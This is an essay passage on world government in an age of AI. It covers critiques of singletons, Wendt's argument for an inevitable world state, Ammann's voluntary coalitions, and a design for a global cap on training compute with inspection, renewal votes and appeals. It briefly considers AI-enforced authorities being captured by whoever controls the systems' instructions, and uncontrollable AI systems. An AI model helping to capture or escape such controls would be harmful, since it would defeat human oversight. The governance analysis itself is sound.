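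Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that no singleton could stay unified this way. It claims that minds and states unite only against outside resistance, so a power without rivals would break into warring factions. It also claims that such a power's values would stop making sense as the power transformed the world they came from. For support, the essay cites mathematical results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself.

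Those theorems rule out certain guarantees, but a world government could last for centuries without a proof that it will. The point about factions is stronger, since empires with no serious rivals have often split. Even so, the eventual collapse of a world tyranny would come too late for people who had lived under it for two hundred years. *God Hates Singletons* also welcomes struggle between powers as part of a process that is good as a whole. Readers who do not share that faith have no reason to expect the winners to be good.

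Capture could happen much sooner than permanent lock-in. If AI systems enforced a world authority's decisions, there would be no human police to refuse an order, and whoever could change the systems' instructions would control the authority, whatever its constitution said. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that enforces a few background rules so discreetly that people hardly notice it. Under such a singleton, people would also struggle to notice if somebody changed the rules.

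### Wendt's argument for a world state

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) that a world state will come whether or not people want one. His argument rests on weapons and recognition. Fearful states keep improving their weapons, which makes war more destructive and gives them a growing reason to provide security jointly. This reason alone is not enough to produce a world state, because nuclear powers can settle for mutual deterrence instead.

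People and groups also want others to recognise them as subjects with rights. A master can force a slave to show respect, but, as the philosopher Hegel observed, respect from someone the master considers worthless is worth little. Unequal arrangements are also expensive to maintain, because those without recognition resist. Wendt expects these pressures to move the world through five stages:

1. States treat one another as enemies without rights.
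2. They recognise one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. They settle disputes peacefully, and recognition extends to one another's citizens.
4. They treat an attack on one as an attack on all.
5. They give a common authority the final say over organised violence.

A conquering empire could skip some stages, but it would be unstable until it recognised the people it had conquered. Setbacks can happen at any stage. Wendt guesses that the process will take another 100 to 200 years.

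As evidence, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (Wendt, 2015) cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units 5,000 years ago. The world now has about 200. The paper also points to European integration and to governments increasingly seeking United Nations (UN) approval before using force. Both trends have since suffered setbacks. Britain left the European Union in 2020, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 without UN approval.

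The desire for recognition can also divide states. The number of states has risen since the Second World War, largely because colonies wanted recognition as independent countries. Wendt thinks this supports his argument, since groups must win recognition before they can join something larger as equals. But once recognised, they may be satisfied and not want to join anything larger. *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (Shannon, 2005) argues that a world state is not inevitable because of human agency.

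Wendt expects unequal rule to fail partly because suppressing people is expensive, but AI could make it cheap by automating surveillance and policing. Rulers might still want respect that people give freely, but Wendt's argument would be weaker if it had to rely on that desire alone.

### Competition as a ruler nobody chose

Wendt replies to Kant that the present system of states is itself a despotism. Each state may decide to kill foreigners for its own security, and those foreigners have no vote and no recourse to a court. Supporters of democracy normally hold that those with power should answer to the people they affect, and this principle also applies across borders. A country cannot justify its borders by holding a vote either, because someone must first decide who may vote.

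Competition also limits people's freedom even when no government intends to harm anyone, as in the example of the two polluting countries. Anyone who opposes a world authority to protect freedom therefore has to explain how people can escape this pressure. Assadi's three conditions are ways to escape it, but only two of them, world government and coordination, involve a joint decision.

Wendt gives three further replies to the fear of despotism. States will probably form a world authority gradually and by consent, and they will demand checks before they join. India shows that a democracy can include over a billion people who speak hundreds of languages. And the authority would need to control only organised violence, leaving schools, culture and most taxes to its members. In *The controversial case for a world government*, Koenig-Archibugi also argues that world government need not bring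 tyranny.

Wendt's reply about consent is the weakest, because checks that founders insist on can fail later. India is also an imperfect comparison, since Indians can leave and foreign critics are beyond their government's reach. His best answer is the limit on the authority's powers. He adds that national armies could remain and enforce common decisions together, which would make capture harder because no single command would control all the force.

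### Ammann's path between domination and erosion

Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, treats unity and competition as two ways to fail. In the first, a company, a government or an AI system gains enough power to impose its aims on everyone. In the second, competition gradually eliminates whatever does not help competitors win, until nobody is directing events. She thinks it will be hard to avoid both.

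She proposes that people and AI systems form voluntary coalitions that look for agreements from which some members gain and none lose. AI would make these deals easier to find, negotiate and verify. A coalition would spend part of the gains on common defences, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA. It would spend another part on benefits for members, so that outsiders would want to join and even powerful members would do better by staying than by attacking.

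This could work only if nobody gained a decisive lead and defence did not require far more resources than attack. Ammann expects AI to improve gradually, with several leading developers for at least some years, and she leans towards thinking defence has the advantage. She acknowledges that nobody knows this with confidence.

Voluntary deals also preserve existing inequalities. Ammann suggests this may be acceptable if everyone's wealth grows fast enough. If one person starts with 2 units of wealth and another with 1, and both double every year, the poorer person is only a year behind. After ten years, they have 2,048 and 1,024. This lag may well be fair enough for living standards, but the richer person still holds two-thirds of the total and can still outbid the other for land, votes or AI advisers. People who want control of common aims need something that does not depend on wealth, such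 as an equal vote.

If everyone must consent, a single member who expects to win a race can refuse to limit it. A federal arrangement deals with this by letting members bind one another on a short list of subjects and decide everything else for themselves. A polycentric arrangement has several such bodies, each with its own subject and members, much as the World Health Assembly and the Montreal Protocol already work. The comparison of ten states with one authority suggests that the list should cover matters in which one member's mistake could ruin everyone.

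### A worldwide limit on large training runs

Suppose states want to limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, because they fear that a large enough training run could produce a system nobody can control. They need to agree on a procedure for deciding how large a run may be, but not on religion, wages or even most uses of AI.

A fixed limit on training compute would not hold capabilities steady if training methods kept improving. If methods became twice as efficient each year, after three years a training run of 100 units could achieve what had once required 800, so the limit would have to fall from 100 to 12.5. The members therefore need a way to revise the limit without negotiating a new treaty each time. They could follow the Montreal Protocol and require a two-thirds majority that includes most of the states with large data centres and most of those without.

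The limit should also expire unless members renew it, perhaps every five years, because the fear behind it may turn out to be wrong. Renewal by simple majority favours neither side. If renewal needed two-thirds of the votes, just over a third of the members could end the limit, and if the limit never expired and repeal needed two-thirds, just over a third could keep it forever.

Authorities have to stop a forbidden training run before it finishes, because a company can copy a finished model and hide it. Even if each of 50 data centres had only a 1% chance per year of completing a forbidden run undetected, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be about 39%. Inspectors would need continuous access to records of chip use, and national authorities would need a legal duty to halt a suspicious run within hours. If a national authority refused, the other members would stop selling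 its country chips and spare parts.

None of this requires a world army. Capture would be harder if an order to halt a run needed approval from officials of several rival states and no AI system could issue one alone.

The right to leave is harder to settle. On most subjects it protects people against a bad authority, but here one departure could defeat the purpose. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Members could agree that a state which leaves must first give up the chips it bought under the agreement. That might keep a small state from leaving, but if a great power with its own chip factories left, the others could do little about it short of war. This is why Wendt thinks any arrangement without a world state will remain unstable. A federal limit therefore depends on the great powers continuing to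 prefer it to a race.

Appeals would matter even if cheating were rare, because most of the runs that officials halt could be legal. Suppose companies start 1,000 large runs a year and 10 of them break the limit. A monitoring system catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, or about 20. Officials would then halt 29 runs, about two-thirds of them by mistake. A flagged run would have to stop at once, but its owner should get a hearing within weeks before judges who do not work for the inspectors or rely on the same monitoring system. If the judges find no breach, the owner should also get compensation.

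Groups other than companies should also be able to appeal. A patients' group might argue that the limit is delaying a medicine, and people living near a data centre might argue that inspectors have ignored a dangerous run. If these groups had no way to be heard, the body could be coherent and effective while answering only to governments and chip owners.

Its officials would probably want more powers. They might argue that a limit on training is useless without control over the chips in hospitals and universities, or over what researchers publish, and they could be right. Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, so a body that could widen its own powers in an emergency would be close to sovereign. Its members could instead let it halt a training run in an emergency but require national parliaments to approve any new subject it wanted to regulate. Parliaments would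 sometimes be too slow, and the members would have to accept that risk to keep the body's task narrow.
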